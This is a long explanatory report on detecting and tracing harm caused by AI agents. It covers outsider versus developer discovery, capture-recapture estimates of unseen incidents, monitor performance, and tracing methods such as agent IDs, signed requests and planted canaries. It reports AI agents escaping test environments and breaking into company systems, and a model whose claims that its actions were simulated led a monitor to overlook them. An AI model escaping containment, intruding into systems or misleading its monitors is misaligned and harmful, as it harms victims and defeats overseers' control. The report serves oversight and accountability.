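Excluding breaches disclosed by the attackers, Verizon's breakdown of discovery methods covers only 204 breaches. If these are the 4% that attackers did not disclose, Verizon knew the discovery method for roughly 5,000 breaches, although some of its other charts cover more than 12,000. The median dwell time for breaches that attackers had not disclosed was 24 days, down from 30 in the 2023 edition. About as many of these breaches took weeks or more to discover as took days or less, and Verizon warns that the sample is too small to say which group is larger.

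### Turning the statistics around

In Mandiant's statistics, "internal" detection means detection by the victim. When an AI agent causes harm, the insiders are its developer and operator, who are on the side the attack comes from, so Mandiant's 48% is not a reliable estimate of how often outsiders will notice such harm first. Mandiant's definition would make Hugging Face's discovery of OpenAI's agents on its servers an internal detection, even though Hugging Face was outside the organisation running the agents. When Anthropic told a company that Claude Opus 4.7 had broken into its database, Mandiant would have called it an external notification, although Anthropic had found the intrusion in its own records.

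Suppose AI agents had carried out every intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases without their operators knowing what they were doing. The 52% of intrusions that victims discovered themselves would then count as discoveries by outsiders. So would most of the 34% that victims learned about from other parties, except where the developer or operator had sent the warning. Outsiders would therefore have noticed first in between 52% and 86% of cases, though the attackers' announcements would be hard to classify.

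Even this range is only an illustration. A human intruder knows about the intrusion from the start, so nobody has needed to ask how often the source of an intrusion notices it. Mandiant also does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and its figures mostly describe people who hide on purpose. An agent that overloads a shop's website while checking prices isn't hiding, so the shop will notice much sooner than a spy's victim would.

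Surveys about AI can also measure harm to the organisations using it rather than harm their AI causes to others. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 13% of organisations had suffered breaches involving their own AI models or applications, for example through a compromised plug-in. The figure does not show how many had AI systems that harmed somebody else.

The evidence about victims does carry over to AI agents. About half of the organisations in Mandiant's sample learned from someone else that an intruder was in their systems, which makes it less surprising that the companies Anthropic contacted in July 2026 had detected nothing. Outside parties took a median of 26 days to warn Mandiant's clients, close to OpenAI's default limit of 30 days for keeping abuse-monitoring logs. If victims of AI agents heard about intrusions at that pace and complained at once, the developer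 would often have only a few days to find the earliest records, and in many cases those records would already be gone.

### Owners of hijacked machines

A closer parallel is a computer that attacks other people without its owner's knowledge. Criminals take over a web server to spread malware, or a home camera to flood a stranger's website with traffic. The device usually keeps working, so the owner has little reason to check it, while the people under attack can see the traffic arriving. They can complain to the owner or to the device's internet provider, and many providers have an address for abuse reports.

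In one of Mandiant's 2025 cases, an intruder got into an organisation's Microsoft 365 accounts and used them to send phishing emails to people inside and outside the organisation. Any recipient who grew suspicious could have told the organisation that something was wrong with its accounts.

In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) tested whether these warnings work by sending detailed reports about some websites that were distributing malware, brief reports about others, and none about the rest. Within a day, 32% of the sites with detailed reports were clean, compared with 13% of those with no report. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Brief reports had about the same effect as no report.

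The reports helped, but they account for only part of the 62%. Judging by the comparison group, nearly half of the sites would have been clean by then anyway. More than a third of the sites were still infected 16 days after somebody had explained the problem in detail.

The result for brief reports is discouraging for victims of AI agents, such as a shop owner who writes only that "your bot is attacking us". Times, network addresses and samples of the requests would give the developer more to work with.

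The outcome also depends on who sends the warning and what they can do if the owner ignores it. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) followed 760,935 website hijackings that Google had detected. When Google contacted the site's manager directly, cleanup was over 50% more likely and infections were at least 62% shorter. Some of this difference may be because managers who had given Google a way to reach them were already more attentive. Fixing the visible problem was not always enough, as attackers compromised over 12% of the sites again within 30 days.

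*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 220 customers of an internet provider. Their devices were infected with Mirai, malware that makes cameras and similar gadgets attack other computers. Emails from the provider had no observable effect compared with sending nothing. When the provider cut customers off from most of the internet and showed them a page explaining why, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared in the trial's comparison group and two other networks, where customers were not notified.

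These studies measure what owners do after a warning, so they can't show how often a stranger was the first to notice. Their subjects also had more reason to cooperate than some operators of AI agents will. The owner of a hijacked camera gains nothing from the attack, but a company whose agent wins back customers by harassing them may like the results. If an agent runs on a developer's service, the developer can suspend the operator's access to the model, which puts it in a similar position to the internet provider in the Mirai trial. A complaint to the developer may therefore achieve more than one sent only to the operator, if it includes enough detail to identify the account.

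## What does discovery by outsiders imply about unseen harm?

When a developer learns of an incident from an outsider's complaint, people tend to draw conclusions about all other incidents too. Some conclude that the developer's monitoring failed, others that a second layer of defence worked, and others suspect that the incident is the visible part of a much larger problem. More than one of these readings can be right, and the Hugging Face intrusion gives some support to all three.

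### Three readings of the same discovery

An outsider's discovery shows that monitoring failed only if insiders had enough information to notice the harm themselves. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had that information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the test run. Experts interviewed for Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) also thought the intrusion exposed major gaps in monitoring. In the PocketOS deletion, however, the model's host could not have known that Jer Crane wanted to keep his data, so his noticing first doesn't show that the host's monitoring failed.

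Outsiders can serve as a second layer of defence only if they stop harm, and some have. Hugging Face locked the agents out, and a student's warning kept malware out of a software project. PyPI's software removed a malicious package, but only after 15 systems had run it. OpenAI argues in its technical report that security controls should be independent of one another, and defences run by strangers are about as independent as a control can be. But nobody planned this layer or checks that it works, so a developer that counts on it is relying on outsiders' security budgets and on luck. In the Hugging Face episode, OpenAI, not a victim's security team, found the four accounts on other services that its agents had entered.

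Anthropic's search of its transcripts comes closest to a direct test for unseen harm. Before the search, outsiders were known to have noticed only part of one incident, the package on PyPI. Anthropic found three more intrusions, but its wider second search found nothing else as severe, which suggests that there was little unseen harm within its own tests and training. There could be much more among customers' agents.

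### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake, including those they never see, by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Epidemiologists apply the same method to lists of patients. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that each surveillance system's list takes the place of a catch, and merging the lists shows which patients appear on both.

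For AI incidents, the two catches would be those that the developer finds (n1) and those that outsiders find (n2), with m incidents found by both. If the two channels work independently, the developer should find the same share of the outsiders' incidents as it does of all incidents:

m / n2 = n1 / total, so total = n1 · n2 / m

In an invented example, a developer finds 40 incidents, outsiders find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The developer has therefore found 12 of the outsiders' 30 incidents, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all incidents, there were 40 / 0.4 = 100 in total. The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so 42 would remain unseen.

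The estimate becomes unstable when few incidents appear on both lists. If only one incident in this example appeared on both, the estimated total would be 1,200, and a second match would halve it to 600. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted version that avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. It gives 97 for the original example. With no overlap it gives 1,270, but an estimate based on no matches is hardly a finding.

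According to the same work, the method requires that the population is clearly defined, researchers can match cases between the lists, neither list relies on the other, and every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list.

### Why the estimate fails for the 2026 cases

The test incidents of 2026 do not meet these conditions. It is reasonably clear who noticed first in seven of them. Insiders eventually found all seven, and outsiders noticed three. The formula gives 7 · 3 / 3 = 7, which would mean that no incidents went unnoticed by both groups.

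This absurd result comes from how the incidents became known. Each one could be counted as an AI incident only because an insider had traced it to an agent. If a company noticed a break-in last spring and blamed a human hacker, that break-in is not among the seven. The list therefore cannot include incidents that only outsiders found, which the formula needs in order to work.

The overlap is also debatable. Willison recounts that OpenAI learned of its responsibility from Hugging Face's reply about the stolen credentials, so someone could reasonably say that OpenAI did not find that intrusion independently. Insiders would then have found six incidents, with an overlap of two, and the estimated total would be 6 · 3 / 2 = 9. Reclassifying this one case would add two unseen incidents to the estimate.

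Dependence between the channels can mislead researchers even when the counts are large. In the table, whose numbers are also invented, there are always 100 incidents, of which the developer finds 40 and outsiders find 30. Only the overlap between their findings changes.

| Relation between the channels | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
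| They tend to find the same incidents | 20 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| They tend to find different incidents | 6 | 200 | 136 | 36 |

Several things lower the estimate for AI agents. An outsider who reports an incident to the developer adds it to the developer's list as well. Both sides can easily spot an agent that makes thousands of noisy requests. Publicity can also lower the estimate if a company that has admitted one incident then searches its records while outside researchers examine its agents more closely.

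Other factors raise the estimate of unseen harm. A person harassed by an agent notices at once, while the developer's logs may show only ordinary messages. An agent that uses a stolen password and changes nothing is easier to find in the logs than from the victim's side. Outsiders and developers therefore find different incidents, and the small overlap makes the number that nobody found look larger than it is. The overlap also shrinks when a developer stops an agent before its target notices anything, or when a researcher fails to match records of the same incident. For example, a researcher who didn't know that Hugging Face's announcement of July 16 and OpenAI's of July 21 described the same intrusion would count two incidents.

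Nobody can say which of these effects is stronger for AI agents. Harm that neither side has any chance of noticing also makes the estimate too low, always, because it appears on neither list. If the example included another 500 such incidents, the formula would still give 100.

Epidemiologists have the same problem, even with far better records. *Legionnaires’ disease*, an analysis of cases in Belgium in 2012, compared official notifications with a list from microbiologists, who were also required to notify cases. The paper warns that this requirement probably made the estimated number of cases too low and the reporting system look more complete than it was. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work showing that researchers cannot directly test whether two sources are independent. Checking for independence requires another source, which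 is why *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. For AI agents, the third source could be the abuse records of platforms such as GitHub, if platforms recorded which accounts belonged to agents.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the formula on a narrower problem with a known answer. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while Theodoro shut down parts of the logging system, so that some actions were missing from every log. One estimate came from comparing the activity logs with the final state of the system, such as which records had changed. Its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

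A second estimate compared only the two activity logs, which had lost records in the same outages. Its interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and it missed an average of 54 out of 316 to 353 actions. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose somewhat more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before, so an analyst looking at the result would have had no reason to doubt it.

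Developers and victims at least have different kinds of evidence, like Theodoro's logs and final state. Two searches by the same company are more like the two activity logs. Anthropic's wider search found only the four incidents it already knew about, so the formula would estimate a total of 4 · 4 / 4 = 4, leaving none undiscovered. But AI systems searched the company's own transcripts both times and may have overlooked the same things. The result is still reassuring about severe intrusions, though less so than the estimate suggests.

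### Why developers miss harm

Some harm goes unnoticed because nobody is watching the agent, as in the outside tests that Anthropic had largely left out of its live monitoring. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported that three weeks of testing with deep access revealed previously unknown weaknesses in the internal monitoring OpenAI had in place on and before July 21.

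In other cases, a monitor raises an alert and a person decides it is harmless. On June 27, a month after the escapes of late May, OpenAI's responders looked into a new alert, judged it harmless, and let the ExploitGym run continue. Anthropic describes a similar problem in training. Its automated monitors flagged training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Anthropic believes such tasks can make models more willing to cause harm. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

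Such mistakes are easy to understand, because harmful runs are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 runs are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every harmful run.

A monitor can also take the agent's statements as true. In September 2026, Anthropic ran several monitors over the transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July, to see what each would have caught. Its offline monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read a transcript after the run, and a second filter then checks what the model flags. "Auto mode" blocks risky actions in Claude Code before they happen. The cyber classifiers stop customers from using Claude for attacks. The percentages are shares of the agent's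 actions, or of its turns for the classifiers. A dash marks a result Anthropic does not give.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | About 1% flagged | About 50% flagged during the attack | Flagged, but only because the model described the harm |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% flagged | – | – |
| Auto mode | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
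| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |

The offline monitor did not flag Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about half of the same actions.

Reading a model's reasoning can still help monitors catch harm. With the internal research model, the offline monitor flagged none of the actions or results themselves. It caught the incident only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. Anthropic suggests that the rest of the transcript may not have made clear that any harm had occurred. Using one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't would probably catch more than using either alone, though Anthropic did not report testing the two together.

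Auto mode also did badly on the research model. Anthropic had told auto mode not to block legitimate hacking exercises, and this attack looked unusually like one. The classifiers did best, and a single flag from them is enough to end a session. But Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity tests, because they flag so much of what the tests ask a model to do. OpenAI likewise claims that the safeguards in its commercial products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

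If both companies are right, developers would miss an obvious cyberattack by a customer's agent less often than the test incidents suggest. That doesn't show that developers would notice other harm, such as a deletion that the operator did not want. The companies also ran these checks on attacks they already knew about, and new attacks are harder to catch. Anthropic's newest monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but this was an especially easy test because Anthropic built them after the incidents to detect attempts to escape a test environment.

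Developers can sometimes study how people react to find misbehaviour that their monitors miss. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from users' responses. This should work best when the user is the one harmed, because an annoyed user often tells the model what it did wrong. A shop owner whose website the agent crashed isn't part of the conversation, so the complaint would have to reach the developer in some other way.

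### Why outsiders miss harm

Weak defences make a company easier to break into and slower to notice a break-in, which probably explains why the victims in Anthropic's cases did not complain. Complaints will therefore come disproportionately from well-defended organisations such as Hugging Face. A developer that hears of one intrusion from a company with a good security team should suspect that its agent has also broken into companies without one.

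Even careful people struggle to notice harm that is slow or widely spread. Suppose an airline's agent wrongly refuses one refund request in fifty. Over 100,000 requests, that affects 2,000 people, but each of them sees a single refusal that looks like any other. The airline could find the error by checking a few hundred decisions, whereas a customer would have to compare their case with those of strangers. News-based databases under-record this kind of harm, and Mengesha and colleagues warn against treating missing data as evidence that no harm occurred.

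Outsiders may also notice the harm without any sign that an AI agent caused it, as PyPI and the student on GitHub did. No one would have counted either case as an AI incident if the people running the tests had not come forward. Failing to identify the agent matters less to the victim than to everyone else, because the agent can continue elsewhere without its developer hearing about it.

### Does a developer that looks harder look worse?

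Searching for harm takes staff and time, and finding it can delay a product. After its July search, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had told executives that new models were not being properly monitored during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper saw the messages, so this evidence is stronger than an anonymous recollection. The employees also said that no extra precautions followed, but that claim rests on their word. Marcus is a longstanding critic of OpenAI and calls for its management to be replaced.

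A thorough search can also damage a developer's reputation. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents. One finds 80% of them and publishes all 16, while the other finds 5% and publishes one. Judged by the published numbers, the careless developer looks sixteen times safer. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count combines how readily people observe and report harm, how widely a system is used, and how often it causes harm per use. Fame distorts the comparison further. Allmendinger and colleagues found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any other company in their sample of US-registered firms except Alphabet, and they caution that databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

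Companies that disclose failures sometimes face only mild criticism. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a new model had revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that the company had paused access. The commentary *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* welcomed the decision but called it a bad sign that such a step counted as good news. OpenAI would probably have faced more criticism if an outsider had found the failures first.

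A developer can defend itself by publishing how it searched along with what it found, but readers still need to interpret the resulting rates carefully. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its later search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The rate fell because the second search included huge numbers of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely, not because Anthropic's models had become thousands of times safer. A fair rate would count only runs in which the agent had a real opportunity to cause the harm.

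Measuring what share of incidents the search catches would be more convincing. A developer could hide 50 realistic fake incidents among its transcripts and have staff who don't know about them run the search. If they find 40 of the 50 fakes and 8 real incidents, the search catches about 80% and the true number of incidents is probably near 10. The fakes would have to be as hard to spot as real incidents, or the search would look better than it is. An outside evaluator should choose them, since the developer has a reason to make them easy to find.

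Developers could also publish how many severe incidents they found themselves and how many they first heard about from others. A company that finds 16 of its 20 known incidents deserves more trust than one that learns of its only known incident from a victim. These counts should exclude minor incidents, because a company could otherwise raise its share of self-found incidents by reporting hundreds of trivial ones.

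*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, recommends that governments require disclosure of severe incidents and set up an anonymous database for voluntary reports, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Mandatory disclosure would help honest developers by making their competitors report too, and anonymity would remove most of the embarrassment. But a company can disclose only the incidents it knows about. If the law punished companies for failing to report known incidents but not for failing to look for them, a cynical company would be safest looking less.

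That temptation is weaker when outsiders are likely to notice the harm. A developer that expects a victim to go public has a good reason to search its records first, and Anthropic started its own search only after OpenAI had to explain what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Developers are under much less pressure to search for an agent that logs in with a valid password, copies some files and leaves, because they can be fairly confident that nobody will complain.

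## How can an affected party trace an agent to those responsible for it?

A developer is under little pressure to act on a complaint unless someone can show that its model was involved. To show that and find the customer behind the agent, someone has to identify the vendor hosting the model, the session the agent ran in, and the operator account the session belongs to. Victims can rarely identify any of these from their own records.

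### What the victim's records show

The most obvious clue is the internet address that a request came from. But many agents run on rented cloud machines, and the cloud company owns the address. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that little ties such an address to the business renting the machine. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues) adds that addresses can change and that several people may share one. An address can also point to another victim, as when OpenAI's agents launched part of their attack on Hugging Face from an application they had taken over at Modal.

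Requests also carry a line of text naming the software that sent them, but anyone can copy the line another program uses. Even a legitimate agent may give the name of an ordinary browser so that pages display properly.

An account name often identifies only an account on one platform. Scott Shambaugh knew from the start that the agent attacking him used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, but he still could not find out who ran the agent.

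An access token is a string that lets software act on a customer's behalf. Railway could tell from the token that the deletion concerned PocketOS, but not whether an agent or Jer Crane himself had used the token. Each token also works at only one service, so tokens cannot link an agent's activity across services or connect a helper agent to the agent that created it.

Ezell and colleagues point out that a user reporting a problem to OpenAI can give the conversation's ID, which lets the company find the right logs. A shop owner whose website an agent has crashed has no such ID, so the problem is harder to report.

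### Identifiers that agents carry

One way to make an agent traceable is for it to show an ID to those it deals with. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, much as each aircraft has its own tail number. An instance is roughly one user's session. An ID for the model alone would not be enough, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently.

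The ID would contain information about the agent and an identifier that combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest including the system's technical documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or were created by it.

The company that runs the AI system for its users, often the model's vendor, would issue an ID and send it with each request to an outside service. The service would check and record the ID. The issuer could withhold the user's name from the service and reveal it only to authorities entitled to see it.

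Before relying on an ID, a service must know that nobody altered it in transit, that the named company issued it, and that it belongs to this agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can handle the first two. Existing standards for attaching origin information to images and other files could help with the third. None of these methods guarantees that the information in the ID is accurate. For example, by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's documentation.

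In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates several others to share the work. The phone company records each calling agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police take those IDs to the companies running the agents and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet providers anyway, so the main benefit would be speed.

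A scammer has reason not to show an ID, and could run an agent without one or use a company that does not issue them. Legitimate businesses may also be reluctant, since websites often block agents they recognise. According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet agent did not identify itself as an agent.

Services could require IDs before letting an agent make phone calls or large payments. Chan and colleagues favour such requirements only where agents can have a large effect on the world, and they would still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with tighter limits on what those agents can do. Otherwise, people who run their own agents could be locked out. A free automated service might issue IDs to these people, as one already issues security certificates to websites.

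A website that also serves ordinary software would find it hard to enforce an ID requirement for agents, because it could not easily tell an agent withholding its ID from an ordinary program that has none.

IDs could also let companies follow an agent, and therefore its user, from site to site, as cookies do. A forged ID might get an innocent user blamed, and Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) said it was too early to judge whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

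### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth, a simpler scheme, is already in use. The company behind an agent creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the secret key and includes the address. The receiving website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Each signature has an expiry time, preferably within 24 hours, because anyone who copies one might be able to reuse it on the same site until then.

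A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's signed identity, so a signature does not prove that an AI model is involved either.

The signature often identifies the platform an agent runs on rather than its operator. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a signed agent as one that end users generally direct and whose requests are signed by the platform it runs on. A shop would therefore know which platform to complain to, which is much better than having only an unknown address at a cloud company. Because the platform sent the request itself, it can probably find the session from the time and the page requested, if it keeps records.

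Use of the scheme has grown since Staufer and colleagues found only one product that signed its requests. According to CHEQ, a company that sells bot protection, Shopify adopted it in May 2026 and Google in June, and Amazon has added it to a browser for agents. But the technical standard was still a draft in September 2026, and Meunier and Major note that most web requests carry no signature.

Nobody seems to have published the share of AI agents' requests that identify who is responsible for the agent. Even the total number of agents' requests is hard to establish, because no company sees the whole web. Cloudflare, whose services millions of websites use, found that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June (Fortune, 2026), but that figure covers every kind of bot, not only AI agents.

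Honest operators have a good reason to sign their agents' requests. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that websites mostly deny agents access, through rules that a few intermediaries enforce for many sites. A signature lets a small operator prove its identity without buying its own block of internet addresses. Shopify also allows signed agents to make more requests.

Signing requests should help most with accidents, because an agent stuck in a loop will keep signing while it overloads a shop's website, whereas an intruder has no reason to sign. The shop cannot infer anything from a missing signature, since most harmless visitors do not sign their requests either.

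### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

Chocron and colleagues propose a method that works without the operator's help. An authority acting for the victim places distinctive content (a "canary") where the agent will read it. If the agent uses a vendor's model, the canary should end up in the vendor's logs, next to the customer's account.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made their connection in a similar way by accident, when Hugging Face's credentials turned up in files OpenAI had preserved. The protocol would produce such a match by design, in four steps.

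The authority first works out what the agent reads and plants the canary there. It can send a message to an agent that answers messages or phone calls, but for an agent that only visits websites, it has to predict where the agent will go next. It then notes when the agent read the canary and sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating vendor. Each vendor searches the sessions active in that window and ranks the matches for its staff to review. The vendor can then warn the operator, suspend the account, or pass the result to the authority for investigation or legal process.

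The simplest canary is an exact piece of text, such as an invented reference number. In tests with conversations and hacking exercises, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code that reached the model. But some codes never reach it, because a phone agent's speech recognition may mishear a reference number, or a browsing agent may omit it when summarising a page. When a language model first extracted the content of web pages, each visible code for which the paper plots results still got through more than 60% of the time.

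The other kind of canary relies on meaning, tone or layout, which usually survive a summary. The authority might call a phone agent and sound angry while steering the conversation to an unusual topic. Many ordinary callers are angry, so the method needs a combination of signals. Suppose five signals each occur independently in 10% of ordinary conversations. About 41% of ordinary conversations would contain at least one signal, but only 0.9% would contain three or more.

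Chocron and colleagues tested this version on computer-generated conversations, real web pages, and an agent solving hacking exercises. They used a language model to work the signals into the text and small classifiers to look for them. The table gives results for operators who are not trying to avoid being traced.

| Material | Signals planted | Signals needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
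|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web pages | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Web pages | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Hacking exercises | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The detection rates are high, but false matches are a serious problem. If 10,000 conversations were active in the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 innocent matches alongside the one the authority wanted. The stricter setting would reduce that to about 20, but with a one-in-five chance of missing the right conversation. A large vendor may have to search far more than 10,000 conversations.

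A second test with new signals should narrow the list. If errors in the two tests were unrelated, only about two of the 10,000 innocent conversations would match both times, and the right agent would match both times in 93% of cases. Even then, a double match would justify a closer look at the account, but suspending a customer on that evidence alone would be unfair.

The real rates could also be worse. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifiers more material, and Chocron and colleagues did not correct for this. The false-match rate for hacking exercises comes from just 150 sessions. When the operator did try to avoid tracing, the detection rate for conversations fell to 19% in one test but stayed at 94% for web pages.

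An exact code is therefore the better choice for an operator who means no harm. It takes little computation to search for, and a long random code will almost never appear in someone else's session by chance.

### What the protocol depends on

The protocol cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on its own machines, because no vendor has a log to search. Even when a vendor does host the model, the protocol works only if the agent reads the planted content. If an agent breaks into a company once and never returns, nobody may have the chance to plant any.

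Chocron and colleagues' definition of an exact-text canary includes any text the agent read that is long enough and unique within the time window. A website that prints a new reference number on every error page may therefore already have a canary it can use to trace the agent, if the vendor still has its logs.

The authority usually doesn't know which vendor to ask, so several vendors have to cooperate. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents they studied rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A few companies could therefore cover much of the market, but the cloud companies that host these models for others would have to be among them. The companies would also have to search their own test runs, because a search limited to customers' accounts would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

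Vendors may hesitate for good reasons. Each search goes through the sessions of customers who have done nothing wrong, and somebody could misuse the system to unmask a person running a lawful agent, such as a journalist researching a company. Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept requests only from authorised parties, limit how many they can make, and keep a record for auditors. The vendor runs the search itself, so the authorised party doesn't see unrelated conversations. These safeguards are sensible, but they depend on who counts as authorised. If only the police qualify, a small shop with a slow website may never get a search.

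### The records that developers and operators should keep

Tracing an agent depends on what records someone has kept. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping records mainly to help investigators explain why an incident happened, but many of these records would also help identify the agent responsible.

| Type of record | What to keep | How it could help with tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside content the model read, its reasoning, its actions and outputs, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers | Matches the victim's account to a session |
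| System documents | Model version, training and testing information, and a log of changes | Shows which version was running, and who else may be using it |
| Tool records | Actions attempted, results, errors, and how the agent got access | Shows whether the agent did what the victim describes |

Tool records should include the tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used it. They should also show whose credentials the agent used, or whether it created its own account. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, with complete logs available to investigators on request.

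Ezell and colleagues recommend that a company keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. In August 2025, Anthropic had a similar policy of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its rules. Ezell and colleagues also suggest that companies could keep logs longer from the outset when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend money from a user's account, which would help when nobody notices an incident before the initial period ends.

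Ezell and colleagues accept that zero data retention can prevent a thorough investigation, but argue that strict eligibility rules could reduce the risk of misuse. For customers with zero-data-retention agreements, a later canary search would probably fail, and the operator's own logs might be the only record of what the agent did.

### From a shop's complaint to an account

Suppose the toy retailer's price-checking agent floods the small shop's website again one Saturday, making about 300 requests a minute from 7:02 to 7:49. The shop's contractor checks the requests and finds no signature. The addresses belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. The contractor sends the times, the addresses and a sample of the requests to the shop's hosting company, whose abuse team has authority to request searches.

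The hosting company limits the addresses to one page a minute, which is enough to keep the shop online. It does not block them completely because the agent would then not read anything the company plants. In place of the price, the company prints "Item ref. KX4-7719-QMB", a code that it shows to no other visitor.

The agent checks prices every morning, so its visits are easy to predict. It loads the page on Sunday at 7:02. The hosting company asks three vendors to search their sessions from 7:00 to 7:05 for the code, assuming each has a contact for such requests. Two find nothing, and the third finds one session.

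The third vendor's staff then check that they have the right agent. Saturday's logs for the same account contain the agent's commands to keep reloading the shop's page, and the times match those in the complaint. The staff save these logs, which would otherwise be deleted after 30 days.

The account belongs to a software company that sells ready-made price-checking agents. The vendor sends the company the session details, and the company identifies the toy retailer as the customer and stops the agent. The shop doesn't need to know the retailer's name to get the agent stopped, but it would need the name to seek compensation.

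If the agent had signed its requests, the contractor would have known on Saturday which company to contact. With an ID, the first email could have included the session number. If the retailer had run the model on rented machines, all three vendors would have found nothing. The shop would then have had to ask the cloud company, which knows who rents the machines but might not reveal the name without a court order.

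## What do the norms for disclosing software flaws offer?

The small shop got the toy retailer's agent stopped because three vendors each had someone to receive the request. Software companies have spent about three decades on the similar problem of getting a stranger's report of a weakness in a product to someone who can fix it before criminals find the same weakness. The usual answer is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the weakness privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed period. Its contact points and coordinators would also help someone whose website an AI agent is overloading, but its timetable is meant for problems that can wait.

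### From a private report to a published repair

Suppose a researcher discovers that a web shop's software lets any customer read other customers' orders. The researcher first needs an address to write to. A company can publish one in security.txt, a small text file at a fixed place on its website. Foudil and Shafranovich specify the format in *RFC 9116*. The file must give a contact and an expiry date, preferably less than a year away so that the details don't go stale. It may also link to the company's disclosure policy and to a key for encrypting the report. Without this file, an email to "security" at the company's domain sometimes works. The project behind *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* runs a public lookup of security contacts.

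The researcher then reports the flaw privately. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the NSA and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, recommends that the company acknowledge the report within a set time, such as two to three business days. Its staff should then judge how serious the flaw is, repair it, and ideally let the researcher check the repair. They should also look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the company's products.

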